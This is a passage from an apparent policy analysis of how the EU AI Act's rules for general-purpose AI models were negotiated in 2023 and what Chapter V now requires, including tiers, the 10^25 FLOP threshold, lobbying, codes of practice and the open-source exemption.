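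### Google's case against thresholds

Google, whose models would likely have faced the strictest duties, opposed thresholds of this kind. Its *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), written in October, describes two hypothetical models trained with the same amount of compute. One developer checks its data for bias and errors and keeps testing the model for safety, while the other does neither. A compute threshold would treat both models alike, though one is clearly safer. Better training methods also let developers achieve the same performance with less compute, so a fixed threshold could miss dangerous models that fall below it.

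Google considered the number of users no better a measure. Millions of people might use one model for trivial tasks, while a few decision-makers in a critical sector could do great harm with another. Regulators would also learn the number only after a model was released.

Google is right that compute does not measure danger, but a compute threshold can still pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Tests can then distinguish careful developers from careless ones. The argument about cheap models is harder to answer, because a model below the threshold might never get that closer look.

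If there had to be an extra tier, Google wanted performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars, to decide which models belonged in it. It conceded that such tests were at an early stage and that capable models are not necessarily risky. It also wanted voluntary codes to settle the details, whereas carmakers in the EU cannot opt out of crash testing. Google preferred the product-safety framing, under which the law would regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications and the Commission would draw up a code of practice with industry for the most advanced models. The cheap but dangerous model would also have escaped binding duties under that plan, unless someone put it to a high-risk use.

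Google had a stronger objection to the number of categories. Negotiators were considering basic duties for all foundation models, and further duties for "very capable foundation models" and "general purpose AI systems at scale". Google could not tell how a foundation model that was not very capable differed from a general-purpose system, and pointed out that nobody had said what specific risk the "at scale" category was meant to address.

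### The tiered approach in October and November

At the trilogue of 24 October 2023, negotiators seemed to agree on a tiered approach, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most powerful. The Parliament gave up its plan to impose the same rules on every foundation model, according to *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023). The heavier duties would fall mainly on the leading developers, most of them outside Europe.

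Spain, which held the Council presidency, presented a draft on 5 November that would require every developer of a foundation model to document the model's performance and limits and show that it complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in the EU's public database, assess their systemic risks and meet auditing obligations. Under a separate rule, a provider that licensed a general-purpose system to a company that used it for a high-risk purpose would have to specify the possible high-risk uses and give the company the information it needed to comply.

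The Spanish draft was close to what Zenner had proposed. Article 28b would have required even a small developer to look for foreseeable risks in its model and reduce them, while the Spanish draft would mainly have required it to describe the model and deal with copyright. The rules for finished systems would still have applied to a hiring tool built on a small model, but the toolmaker would again have depended on a developer with no duty to look for such risks.

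The Parliament and the Council still disagreed about who should define the most powerful models. The Council wanted to leave the criteria to the Commission, which would have 18 months from the Act's entry into force to set them. The Council had planned the same delay for general-purpose systems in its December 2022 text. The Parliament thought the decision too important to delegate and wanted the criteria in the Act itself. They had not settled this disagreement by 9 November, when France, Germany and Italy came out against any binding rules for foundation models.

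## November–December 2023: three governments object, and a compromise is reached

The talks broke down on Friday 10 November 2023. France and Germany wanted to withdraw the tiered approach that negotiators had seemed to accept in October, and the Parliament's representatives, including Kai Zenner, walked out of the meeting. The following Wednesday, Zenner told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room he would have given the Act "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing, but that he now thought the odds were even.

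Negotiators had little time left, as Spain's Council presidency ended with the year. DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023) predicted that Belgium, next in line, would have only a few weeks to finish the law before the Parliament dissolved for the June 2024 elections. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, treated the session planned for 6 December as the deadline. Besides the dispute over general-purpose models, negotiators had to settle police use of remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, and the division of enforcement powers between the EU and national authorities. Tudorache said they had to solve all three disputes in parallel.

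On 17 November, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, had written to the negotiators to oppose the two tiers. The governments' paper followed a day later.

### What the three governments proposed

According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, France, Germany and Italy circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* on Saturday 18 November. It was a non-paper, the Brussels term for an informal document that sets out a position without committing anyone to it. In it, the three governments welcomed the 2021 draft and insisted that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such".

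The three governments accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems, which companies could make available for specific applications, and thought that European standards under the New Legislative Framework could support those rules. For the underlying foundation models, they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They also opposed a second tier for the most capable models.

The only mandatory part of this self-regulation would have been for each developer to write and make available a model card, a document describing how a model works and what it can and cannot do. The governments' examples of its contents were the number of parameters, the intended use and potential limitations, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

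An AI governance body could have helped to write guidelines and checked the cards. Companies would have had an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would have published suspected violations. There would have been no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during an observation period and did not correct the breaches, the EU could then have introduced sanctions after an impact assessment. The governments did not say how long the observation period would last.

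Under this plan, a card with bias results would have given the CV toolmaker from the earlier example more information than the 2021 draft guaranteed. But the toolmaker would have had no right to anything the developer left out, and the entry for "intended use" would have meant little for a model sold for almost any use.

### Whether risk arises only in use

The governments mainly argued that the "inherent risks" lie in applications of AI and not in the technology. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, gave a different reason, saying that Europe had to regulate applications and not technology "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide" (Reuters report in Euronews, *EU AI Act*). His argument is about competition, and it could be right even if the models themselves were dangerous.

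The place where harm occurs doesn't settle who should have to prevent it. A model on an unused server hurts nobody, and neither does a teddy bear still in its box, but product law requires the bear's manufacturer to check the eyes before the first sale because the manufacturer is the one who can fix them.

Critics of the joint paper argued that AI has some faults that only the model's developer can fix. The campaign group Future of Life Institute pointed out in *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) that choices about data and design affect a model's safety throughout its life. A company building an application can reduce factual mistakes, but it has to start from the model's existing accuracy. The group added that developers such as OpenAI treat their models as products in their own right by charging for access to them.

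The institute overstated its case when it wrote that biased training data would increase discriminatory output whatever product developers do. The CV toolmaker can test for some biases and correct them through its instructions to the model, but it struggles with biases it doesn't think to test for and those that no instruction removes. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, made the more careful claim that some risks come from the context in which a model is used and others from how it is developed, and that small companies might be unable to fix the second kind.

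Deliberate misuse is a harder case for the governments' position. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with malware isn't using a hiring tool or a credit-scoring system, so a list of high-risk uses doesn't cover the request. Rules for general-purpose systems, which the governments supported, could have applied to the company running the chatbot, but it is not clear that they would have applied to a developer that published a model's parameters for anyone to download and offered no system of its own.

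The governments opposed a legal duty for developers to take precautions with the model itself, but they supported some such precautions. They wanted codes of conduct to secure foundation models "against abuse", and they named red-teaming as something a model card should report.

### Untested rules and unenforced codes

The governments also opposed "un-tested norms" for models. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* had made a similar complaint in October about hasty and substantive changes without proper assessment or evidence. The complaint was fair, because negotiators were designing a new branch of the law in the last weeks of the talks, and between 28 November and 6 December they changed the compute threshold for the upper tier by a factor of ten.

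The Future of Life Institute noted that Google researchers had introduced model cards in 2019 and that companies already used them widely. It saw this as a reason to think that requiring them would change nothing. Cards also rely on the developer's own assessment, and describing a bias does not remove it.

The dispute over codes was mostly about enforcement. The institute argued that companies could interpret a code selectively or leave it, as X (formerly Twitter) had left the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation without the Commission being able to stop it. In *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Jascha Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions. He described the joint proposal as little more than a declaration of lofty principles with no external check.

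The three governments proposed a body that could check model cards and publish suspected violations. Bad publicity can matter to a company that sells to banks and hospitals. But sanctions would have come later and applied only to repeated breaches of transparency requirements, so a developer that honestly reported alarming test results in its model card would not have risked one.

Another option besides voluntary codes and detailed rules was to set a binding duty in law and let companies use a code to show how they meet it. Kutterer writes that the Commission had spent a decade encouraging voluntary codes on hate speech, child safety and disinformation, often because member states were reluctant to harmonise their laws or because technology had moved ahead of those laws. Many of these codes were later due to become codes under the Digital Services Act, which requires companies to reduce risks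 whether or not they take part in a code. Such a code can change quickly as testing methods improve. The December compromise also combined a binding duty with a code.

### The cost to start-ups and to their customers

The economic argument began well before November. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks for anyone developing or using foundation models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to the Paris start-up Mistral AI, wrote that the Parliament's provisions would in effect prevent European large language models from emerging.

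Mistral had 18 employees in the autumn of 2023, so a documentation duty would have burdened it more than Google. But it had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding, and its German counterpart, Aleph Alpha, had recently raised $500 million. With that much funding, paperwork alone seems unlikely to have put either company out of business, though this does not prove that they could have afforded to comply with the proposed rules.

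If developers have no duties, the companies that build on their models have to do more of the work. Bareis counted thousands of these companies, including public agencies and small businesses, and the Future of Life Institute pointed out that the European Digital SME Alliance had raised the same concern on behalf of 45,000 enterprises. A developer can examine its training data once, but if it doesn't, each of its customers has to look for the effects from outside, and many will run the same tests and miss the same faults.

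The argument about start-ups is good against the Parliament's June text, which applied to developers of every size, but much weaker against the tiers. Corporate Europe Observatory cites an estimate by The Future Society, a think tank, that the top tier then under discussion would have covered about ten providers, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. A government that mainly wanted to spare small European developers had good reason to accept the tiers.

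Reuters reported that the three governments feared customers would trust European providers less if only the large, mostly American companies had to follow the rules. It linked this fear to the Parliament's June proposal, which it said would at first bind only major providers, but that description fits the October tiers better. The worry is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that rules would crush European developers, because it assumes that customers value compliance.

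A successful start-up might end up in the upper tier itself, which could have given start-ups another reason to dislike the tiers. The Mozilla Foundation accepted that rules aimed at the biggest companies could also cover their challengers. It proposed keeping the tiers but letting some developers, such as a small company or research non-profit with an advanced open-source model, apply to have certain duties waived.

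### Whether model rules abandon the risk-based approach

The three governments held that the Act was risk-based because it regulated applications, and that rules for models would break with that design. Kutterer disagrees, arguing that systemic risks are by nature not confined to one use, so adding them widens the range of risks the Act covers without departing from its approach. She also sees the information duties for all general-purpose models as a continuation of the 2021 draft, which already expected suppliers to cooperate. Her career does not point to an obvious side, since she worked at Microsoft for 15 years and before that led the legal department of BEUC, the European consumer organisation.

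The two positions rest on different meanings of "risk-based". One is that greater risks should bring heavier duties, which makes a tier for models that could do unusual damage risk-based. The other is that a system's use must determine its duties, so no rule for a model can qualify. The 2021 draft fit both meanings, and nobody had to choose between them while each AI product had one purpose.

Kutterer's paper also partly supports the governments. She notes that narrow models, which do one specialised task, can have the same known problems as general-purpose ones, such as biased data. Yet a company that builds a high-risk system on a general-purpose model has a right to documentation, while one that builds on a narrow model still has to obtain what it needs by contract. She finds the reason for this difference obscure. The lower tier's duties therefore depend on the kind of model and not on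 how risky it is, which is close to what the governments meant by regulating the technology as such. Her conclusion holds better for the upper tier, if high capability is a fair sign of high risk.

### Lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha

France and Germany were each home to a company with an interest in the outcome. Much of what is known about those companies' lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory and two allied groups, LobbyControl in Germany and the Observatoire des Multinationales in France. All three oppose corporate influence, but many of their findings concern meetings, appointments and documents that others can check.

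Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that Mistral's representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, just over two months after the company was founded. Mistral and another start-up, Dust, also attended a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" make an announcement based on it the next. The quotation does not name the announcement. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) reports that Mistral opened a Brussels lobbying office that summer, with Cédric O in charge of EU relations. As a minister in 2022, O had called for more regulation, even if that meant different rules in Europe and the United States.

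Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Wissing and the economy minister, Robert Habeck, 12 times. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole cabinet at its August retreat. In lobbying papers that LobbyControl obtained, the company insisted that the law should regulate applications, not models. The German government later took the same position.

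Corporate Europe Observatory's conclusion that the two companies "tipped the scales" is an inference. The argument about applications was older than either company's campaign. Microsoft used it in a meeting with the Commission in March 2023, and OpenAI had used it before ChatGPT came out. The Commission's original design for the Act also followed this approach. A German official could have heard the argument from many people, or simply believed it. The documents show that the companies had access and that the governments ended up agreeing with them, but not what the governments would have done without that access. It would be surprising if the access had made no difference. Corporate Europe Observatory also does not name a company behind Italy's position.

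The suggestion that Mistral was acting for Microsoft has less support. In February 2024 the two companies announced a partnership that included a €15 million investment. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether they had been preparing the deal during the negotiations, since people involved in the talks had noticed the big American companies lobbying less towards the end. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to look into it. The timing justified the question, but neither Bertuzzi's observation nor the politicians' request is evidence of an arrangement.

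Both start-ups were content with the result. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis said the current version was fine. After Mistral announced that it would commit to the Code of Practice under the Act, Aleph Alpha did so in July 2025, as MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU’s code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported.

### From the Commission's compromise to the deal

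The Commission circulated its compromise on 19 November, one day after the governments' paper. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the text replaced the term "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models" and distinguished these from general-purpose AI systems. Every developer would have to keep technical documentation of the kind found in model cards, and codes of practice would help put the rules into effect. *AI Act at risk* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, found that the proposal kept the tiers but weakened the regulation overall. The proposal became the basis for the remaining talks.

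The proposal gave the governments the model cards, codes and distinction between models and systems they had asked for, while keeping the legal duties for models that the Parliament wanted. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiators with Tudorache, had already suggested on 15 November that leaving details to a future AI body might unblock the talks, though he disliked the idea. In a working document of 24 November, the Parliament's side accepted codes of practice on the condition that the codes supplemented binding transparency rules for all foundation models rather than replacing them, and that smaller companies, civil society and academics drafted them.

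On 28 November the Spanish presidency sent a version of the proposal to the member states' ambassadors. In the covering note, the Council of the EU said the proposal contained "only very limited obligations". It also argued that covering general-purpose models kept the law technology-neutral, while the three governments thought rules for models would destroy that neutrality. On the same day, AI experts wrote to the German government that dropping foundation models from the law would lead to "a historic failure".

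*Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, shows that the text changed again before the last session. The table compares this proposal with the two earlier ones.

| | Joint paper, 18 November | Presidency text, 28 November | Negotiating text, 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for every model | A model card | Documentation, information for downstream providers, a copyright policy, a summary of training content, model evaluation, marking of AI-generated output | The same, but without model evaluation; the marking duty moves to another part of the Act |
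| Upper tier | None | Presumed capability above 10^26 FLOP; presumed reach from 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Presumed capability above 10^25 FLOP |
| Extra duties in the upper tier | None | Help with drawing up codes; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from cyberattack | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model; evaluate it; test it adversarially; report its energy use |
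| Showing compliance | The card, which a governance body could check | An approved code of practice or other adequate means | A code of practice until a harmonised standard exists; in the upper tier, the Commission must approve any alternative |
| Changing the thresholds | Not applicable | By the Commission, under a committee of member states | By the Commission, subject to a veto by the Parliament or the Council |

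Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, still about 30 times the compute used for GPT-3, put more models in the upper tier. But moving model evaluation into that tier meant that most developers would no longer have to evaluate their models to a common standard and would only have to document whatever testing they had done.

The proposals combined methods from both framings. Kutterer compares the two tiers to the Digital Services Act, which has basic duties for all platforms and heavier ones for very large platforms. A developer could also argue to the Commission that its model exceptionally posed no systemic risk despite meeting the criteria, a procedure similar to one in the EU's Digital Markets Act. Harmonised standards and their presumption of conformity came from product law.

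The last negotiating session began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December. According to Agence Europe, the negotiators agreed on rules for foundation models and general-purpose systems before they paused at 1 p.m. on Thursday. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, told journalists at a Science Media Center (2023) briefing that day that there seemed to be a compromise on foundation models. The institutions announced agreement on the whole Act on 8 December.

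### What each side gained

Supporters of rules for models obtained binding duties for every developer of a general-purpose model and a second tier of duties for developers of the most capable ones. The deal put an initial threshold into the Act itself, as the Spanish presidency's text of 28 November had. The Parliament also gained a veto over later changes to the threshold, although the presidency had told ambassadors that it would insist on a committee of member states. A new AI Office inside the Commission would supervise the models, while national authorities remained responsible for most AI systems.

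The three governments obtained codes of practice as the main way to show compliance, and light duties for most developers. Only developers in the upper tier would have to look for risks and reduce them, a duty that the Parliament's June text had placed on all developers. Open-source models below that tier were exempt from everything except the copyright duties. The threshold was also high enough that nearly all developers fell below it at first. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only system in the world above it, though this was an estimate because OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4.

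Observers disagreed about who had won. Agence Europe wrote that the Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed", while Corporate Europe Observatory called the three governments' campaign largely successful. When the Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, Huang, a reporter at The Information, wrote that the EU had loosened the rules after pushback from countries like France, Germany and Italy. The deal was a defeat for the governments compared with their joint paper, in which they had wanted no second tier and no initial sanctions, but it was clearly better for them than the Parliament's June text.

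The text of the agreement was not yet public, so Kutterer had to base her January 2024 analysis on a leaked draft of 7 December. Technical talks on the wording were due to continue until 9 February.

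## 2024: what the Act requires of general-purpose models

The final Act sets out the December compromise in a separate chapter, Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56). Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's edition, prints these articles next to the recitals that explain them. The rules for high-risk systems are in Chapter III and still depend on a system's intended purpose, a term that Chapter V never uses. The model duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

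### The three definitions

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, contains 68 definitions. Points 63 to 65 determine which models fall under Chapter V and which of those face the heavier duties.

Point 63 of Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as a type of AI model. Article 3 defines "AI system" but not "AI model". The definition mentions training on large amounts of data with self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, such as the next word, without labels from people. The Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the German regulator, gives the text with the word "including" before this phrase. Self-supervision is therefore an example, and a developer can't avoid the rules by training its model some other way.

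The model must also display "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. This test depends on what the model can do, not on what its provider intended, so GPT-3, which the 2021 draft did not provide for, meets it easily. The definition applies whether the developer sells access online or lets people download the model. Other companies must also be able to build the model into a variety of systems, even if none has done so.

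The definition leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that Article 2(8) also excludes them. These exclusions matter for a company that runs a powerful model in-house for months before releasing it.

None of these phrases contains a number. Recital 98 gives a billion parameters as a rough marker of generality. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) later added a marker of 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language, images or video, though some models above it do not qualify as general-purpose and some below it do. GPT-3 would be just above the 10^23 marker.

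Point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown. The test is purely relative, so even if every model were harmless, the most advanced would still have high-impact capabilities. A leading model can also stop meeting the definition without changing, because other models improve.

Point 65 defines systemic risk, which has to meet several conditions:

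- It is a risk, which the Act defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity.
- It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. A danger that any cheap model poses equally would not seem to qualify.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market. This impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
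- It can spread at scale across the value chain, for example from one model to the hundreds of products that other companies have built on it.

The European Commission describes this more simply as large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day or from other models with an equivalent impact. The examples in Recital 110 include loss of human control, models that copy themselves, disinformation, bias against individuals or communities, cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A model need not be advanced to be biased, so the bias example is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Legal scholars have since debated whether systemic risk is a coherent category.

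### The threshold, worked through

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs in the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Evaluating capabilities takes tests that legislators did not have in 2024, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still has that figure.

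The estimate behind GPT-3's figure, 6 × parameters × training tokens, works here too. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

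and stays below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the same model needs 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and crosses it. The crossing point is at about 16.7 trillion tokens. An example from the Commission's guidelines fits the same formula. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

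The law counts cumulative compute, so a model can reach the upper tier even if its main training run falls below the threshold. Recital 111 includes the compute for everything a developer does to improve the model before deployment, such as fine-tuning it or using other models to generate training data. Suppose the developer in the example stops the main run at 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and uses another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP on these other steps. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the model in the upper tier.

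The guidelines also let a developer estimate training compute from its use of graphics processors, according to *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, a note by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. If 10,000 chips each perform 400 trillion operations a second in practice, they reach 10^25 operations after 29 days. In its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission put the cost of training a model with that much compute at tens of millions of euros. That would be too expensive for most start-ups, though not for one with Mistral's funding.

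### Notification and rebuttal

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Recital 112 explains that training takes planning and that companies reserve computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. A developer that has booked enough chips to train on 20 trillion tokens may have to notify the Commission before the model exists. Product law has no real equivalent, since a toy maker doesn't have to tell the authorities anything while it is still making a prototype. The recital says early notice is especially important for open-source models, because safeguards are harder to add once anyone can download the model.

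With its notification, the developer may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For instance, the developer might have used its compute inefficiently and produced a model far less capable than the leading ones. The Commission's FAQ confirms that a lack of high-impact capabilities is a valid argument. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the Commission must reject arguments that lack sufficient support.

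The extra duties apply from the time a model meets the threshold, including while the Commission considers the developer's arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer. A developer that does nothing to comply in the meantime is therefore taking a risk, even if it is sure of its case.

### Designation of models below the threshold

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still enter the upper tier if its capabilities match those of the leading models. Its developer must then notify the Commission, as it would for a model above the threshold. But the developer has little to check the model against, because Article 51 mentions "indicators and benchmarks" without naming any.

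The Commission can also designate a model, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on benchmarks, including how many tasks it can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
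- its reach in the EU market, which the annex presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access, and its number of registered end users

These criteria are close to the ones Kai Zenner had proposed for "systemic foundation models". The Spanish presidency's November text had made 10,000 business users a threshold for the upper tier, but in the Act that number is only a factor in the European Commission's decision. In its guidance on AI agents, the Commission adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A small model that can operate other software by itself may therefore be a better candidate for designation than a larger one that only answers questions.

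A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must also publish a list of upper-tier models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

Chapter V sets no date on which an outdated model leaves the upper tier, and the compute used to train a model can't fall over time, whereas a platform can leave supervision under the Digital Services Act by losing users. One way for a model to leave the tier is for the Commission to raise the threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold and add benchmarks or indicators when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance because algorithms have improved. It does so by delegated act, which it adopts alone but the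 Parliament or the Council can block. It can rewrite the criteria in Annex XIII by the same procedure.

### What every developer must do

Article 53 gives the provider of any general-purpose model four main duties:

- write technical documentation on the model, including how it was trained and tested and the results of its evaluation, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request
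- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting copyright holders' refusals to let others mine their works for data
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template

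Developers must also cooperate with the authorities. Under Article 54, a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there before placing a model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

Under recital 106, the copyright duty unusually applies wherever the training took place, so that no company gains an advantage in Europe from laxer copyright rules elsewhere. However, under recital 108, the AI Office checks only whether a developer has a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, and does not review the data work by work.

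Apart from the copyright duty, these duties require providers to describe the model. Under Recital 109, they are lighter still for small companies, and a company that modifies a model need only document its own changes. The Commission treats such a company as a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model with 10 trillion tokens, that threshold is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than most companies would use to adapt someone else's model.

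### What developers of the most capable models must add

Article 55 requires developers in the upper tier to evaluate their models using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). Recital 114 calls for evaluation particularly before the first release and allows either internal or independent outside testers.

They must also assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level" that may come from developing, selling or using the model. The Act does not specify how low a risk must be before a developer may release the model, which leaves much to the Code of Practice. Chapter V requires no certificate or CE mark, so a developer can release its model based on its own assessment, without anyone's approval. According to the recital, developers should continue that assessment throughout the model's life.

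Developers must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. According to recital 115, this covers leaks and theft of the model as well as attempts to bypass its safety measures. For a downloadable model, protection against theft matters only until its release.

Finally, developers must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, without undue delay. The definition of a serious incident suits this duty poorly because it covers only an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads to death, serious damage, major disruption of infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. The theft of a model's parameters might be among the AI Office's greatest worries, but it would not clearly count until someone used the stolen model to cause one of these harms.

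### How developers show compliance

A developer can rely on a code of practice for both sets of duties until a harmonised standard exists. Following the standard then creates a presumption of conformity, as it does for toys. A code has a weaker legal effect because developers may use it to demonstrate compliance, but it does not create that presumption. A developer that follows neither must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

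Article 56 made the AI Office responsible for getting a code written by 2 May 2025. The Office could invite developers and national authorities to take part, with support from civil society, academics and downstream companies. A developer below the upper tier can limit its commitment to the parts of the code on Article 53. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself. It can also approve a code and give it "general validity" in the EU. Signing is voluntary, but even a reluctant developer has a reason to sign, because it would otherwise have to convince the Commission on its own that it complies.

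### The open-source exemption

Developers of free and open-source models do not have to write the technical documentation for authorities or the information for downstream companies. Those outside the EU do not need a representative either. These exemptions apply only if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer publishes the model's parameters, its architecture and information on its use.

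The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory for open-source models. Recital 104 gives the sensible reason that publishing a model's parameters reveals little about its training data. The exemption does not cover open-source models with systemic risk, which must meet every duty in Articles 53 to 55.

A model does not qualify for the exemption if its provider charges for it or makes money from it indirectly, such as through paid technical support or the use of personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability (Recital 103). Putting a model on a public repository does not in itself count as making money from it. A company that gives its model away but earns its income from support contracts would therefore have to write the documentation, while a university that publishes the same model would not.

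The exemption for open models shifts work to downstream companies, as the Ada Lovelace Institute had warned. These companies can inspect an open model far more closely than a closed one, but a small toolmaker may still learn more from ten pages of clear documentation than from 100 billion parameters.

### Where the provisions came from

Legislators assembled Chapter V mostly from existing laws, and some of the wording is the same. Both Chapter V and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 competition law for the largest online platforms, let a company submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" for an exception with its notification. Both also use the figure of 10,000 business users.

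| Provision in the AI Act | Source | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Most duties begin with placing on the market (Articles 3(9), 53 and 54) | Product law | The trigger now covers a model with no intended purpose; notification can come earlier |
| Technical documentation, and a ten-year period for keeping it (Articles 53 and 54) | Product law | There is no declaration of conformity or CE mark |
| Presumption of conformity through harmonised standards (Articles 53(4) and 55(2)) | Product law | Codes of practice fill the gap until standards exist |
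| Designation by the Commission (Articles 51 and 52, Annex XIII) | Digital Services Act | The Commission weighs capabilities as well as reach; a platform's designation depends on its number of users |
| Continuing assessment and reduction of systemic risks (Article 55) | Digital Services Act | The risks must be specific to high-impact capabilities; there is no compulsory yearly audit |
| Notification and rebuttal of a presumption (Article 52) | Digital Markets Act | The developer has two weeks to notify instead of two months |
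| Copyright policy (Article 53) | The EU's 2019 copyright directive | Developers need a policy wherever they trained the model |
| Compute threshold (Article 51(2)) | No earlier EU law | President Biden's 2023 order used the same kind of measure, set ten times higher |

The Act's documentation requirements for general-purpose models come mostly from product law, and its method for choosing which companies to watch comes from platform law. The similarity to platform law is weaker than it looks, because auditors can examine what a very large platform did to its users in the past year, while a model's developer has to assess harms that may never have happened, in products it may not know about.

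### When a high-risk system contains a general-purpose model

If the CV toolmaker builds on the example model trained on 20 trillion tokens, both regimes apply. The developer has the duties in Articles 53 and 55 whatever its customers do with the model. The toolmaker has the duties of a high-risk provider, and the employer that buys the tool has those of a deployer. In 2026 legislators postponed the high-risk rules, so for now the developer's duties apply without the toolmaker's.

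The Act gives the toolmaker a right to information that the 2021 draft did not. According to the Commission's FAQ, the developer must provide information including the model's intended tasks, its technical specifications, instructions for integrating it, and the type, origin and selection of its training data. The developer must also keep this information up to date, which helps if a new version of the model makes the toolmaker's earlier tests unreliable. The FAQ lists evaluation results among the information for authorities but not for toolmakers, so the toolmaker may still not learn in which languages the developer tested for bias. The developer can also withhold trade secrets.

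The European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended in 2026, partly fills the gap by requiring the maker of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply fully. Suppliers of most open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of open-source general-purpose models are not. A developer with no duty to provide documentation under Article 53 may therefore still have to provide it to the maker of a high-risk system. It is hard to see how this would work for a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded.

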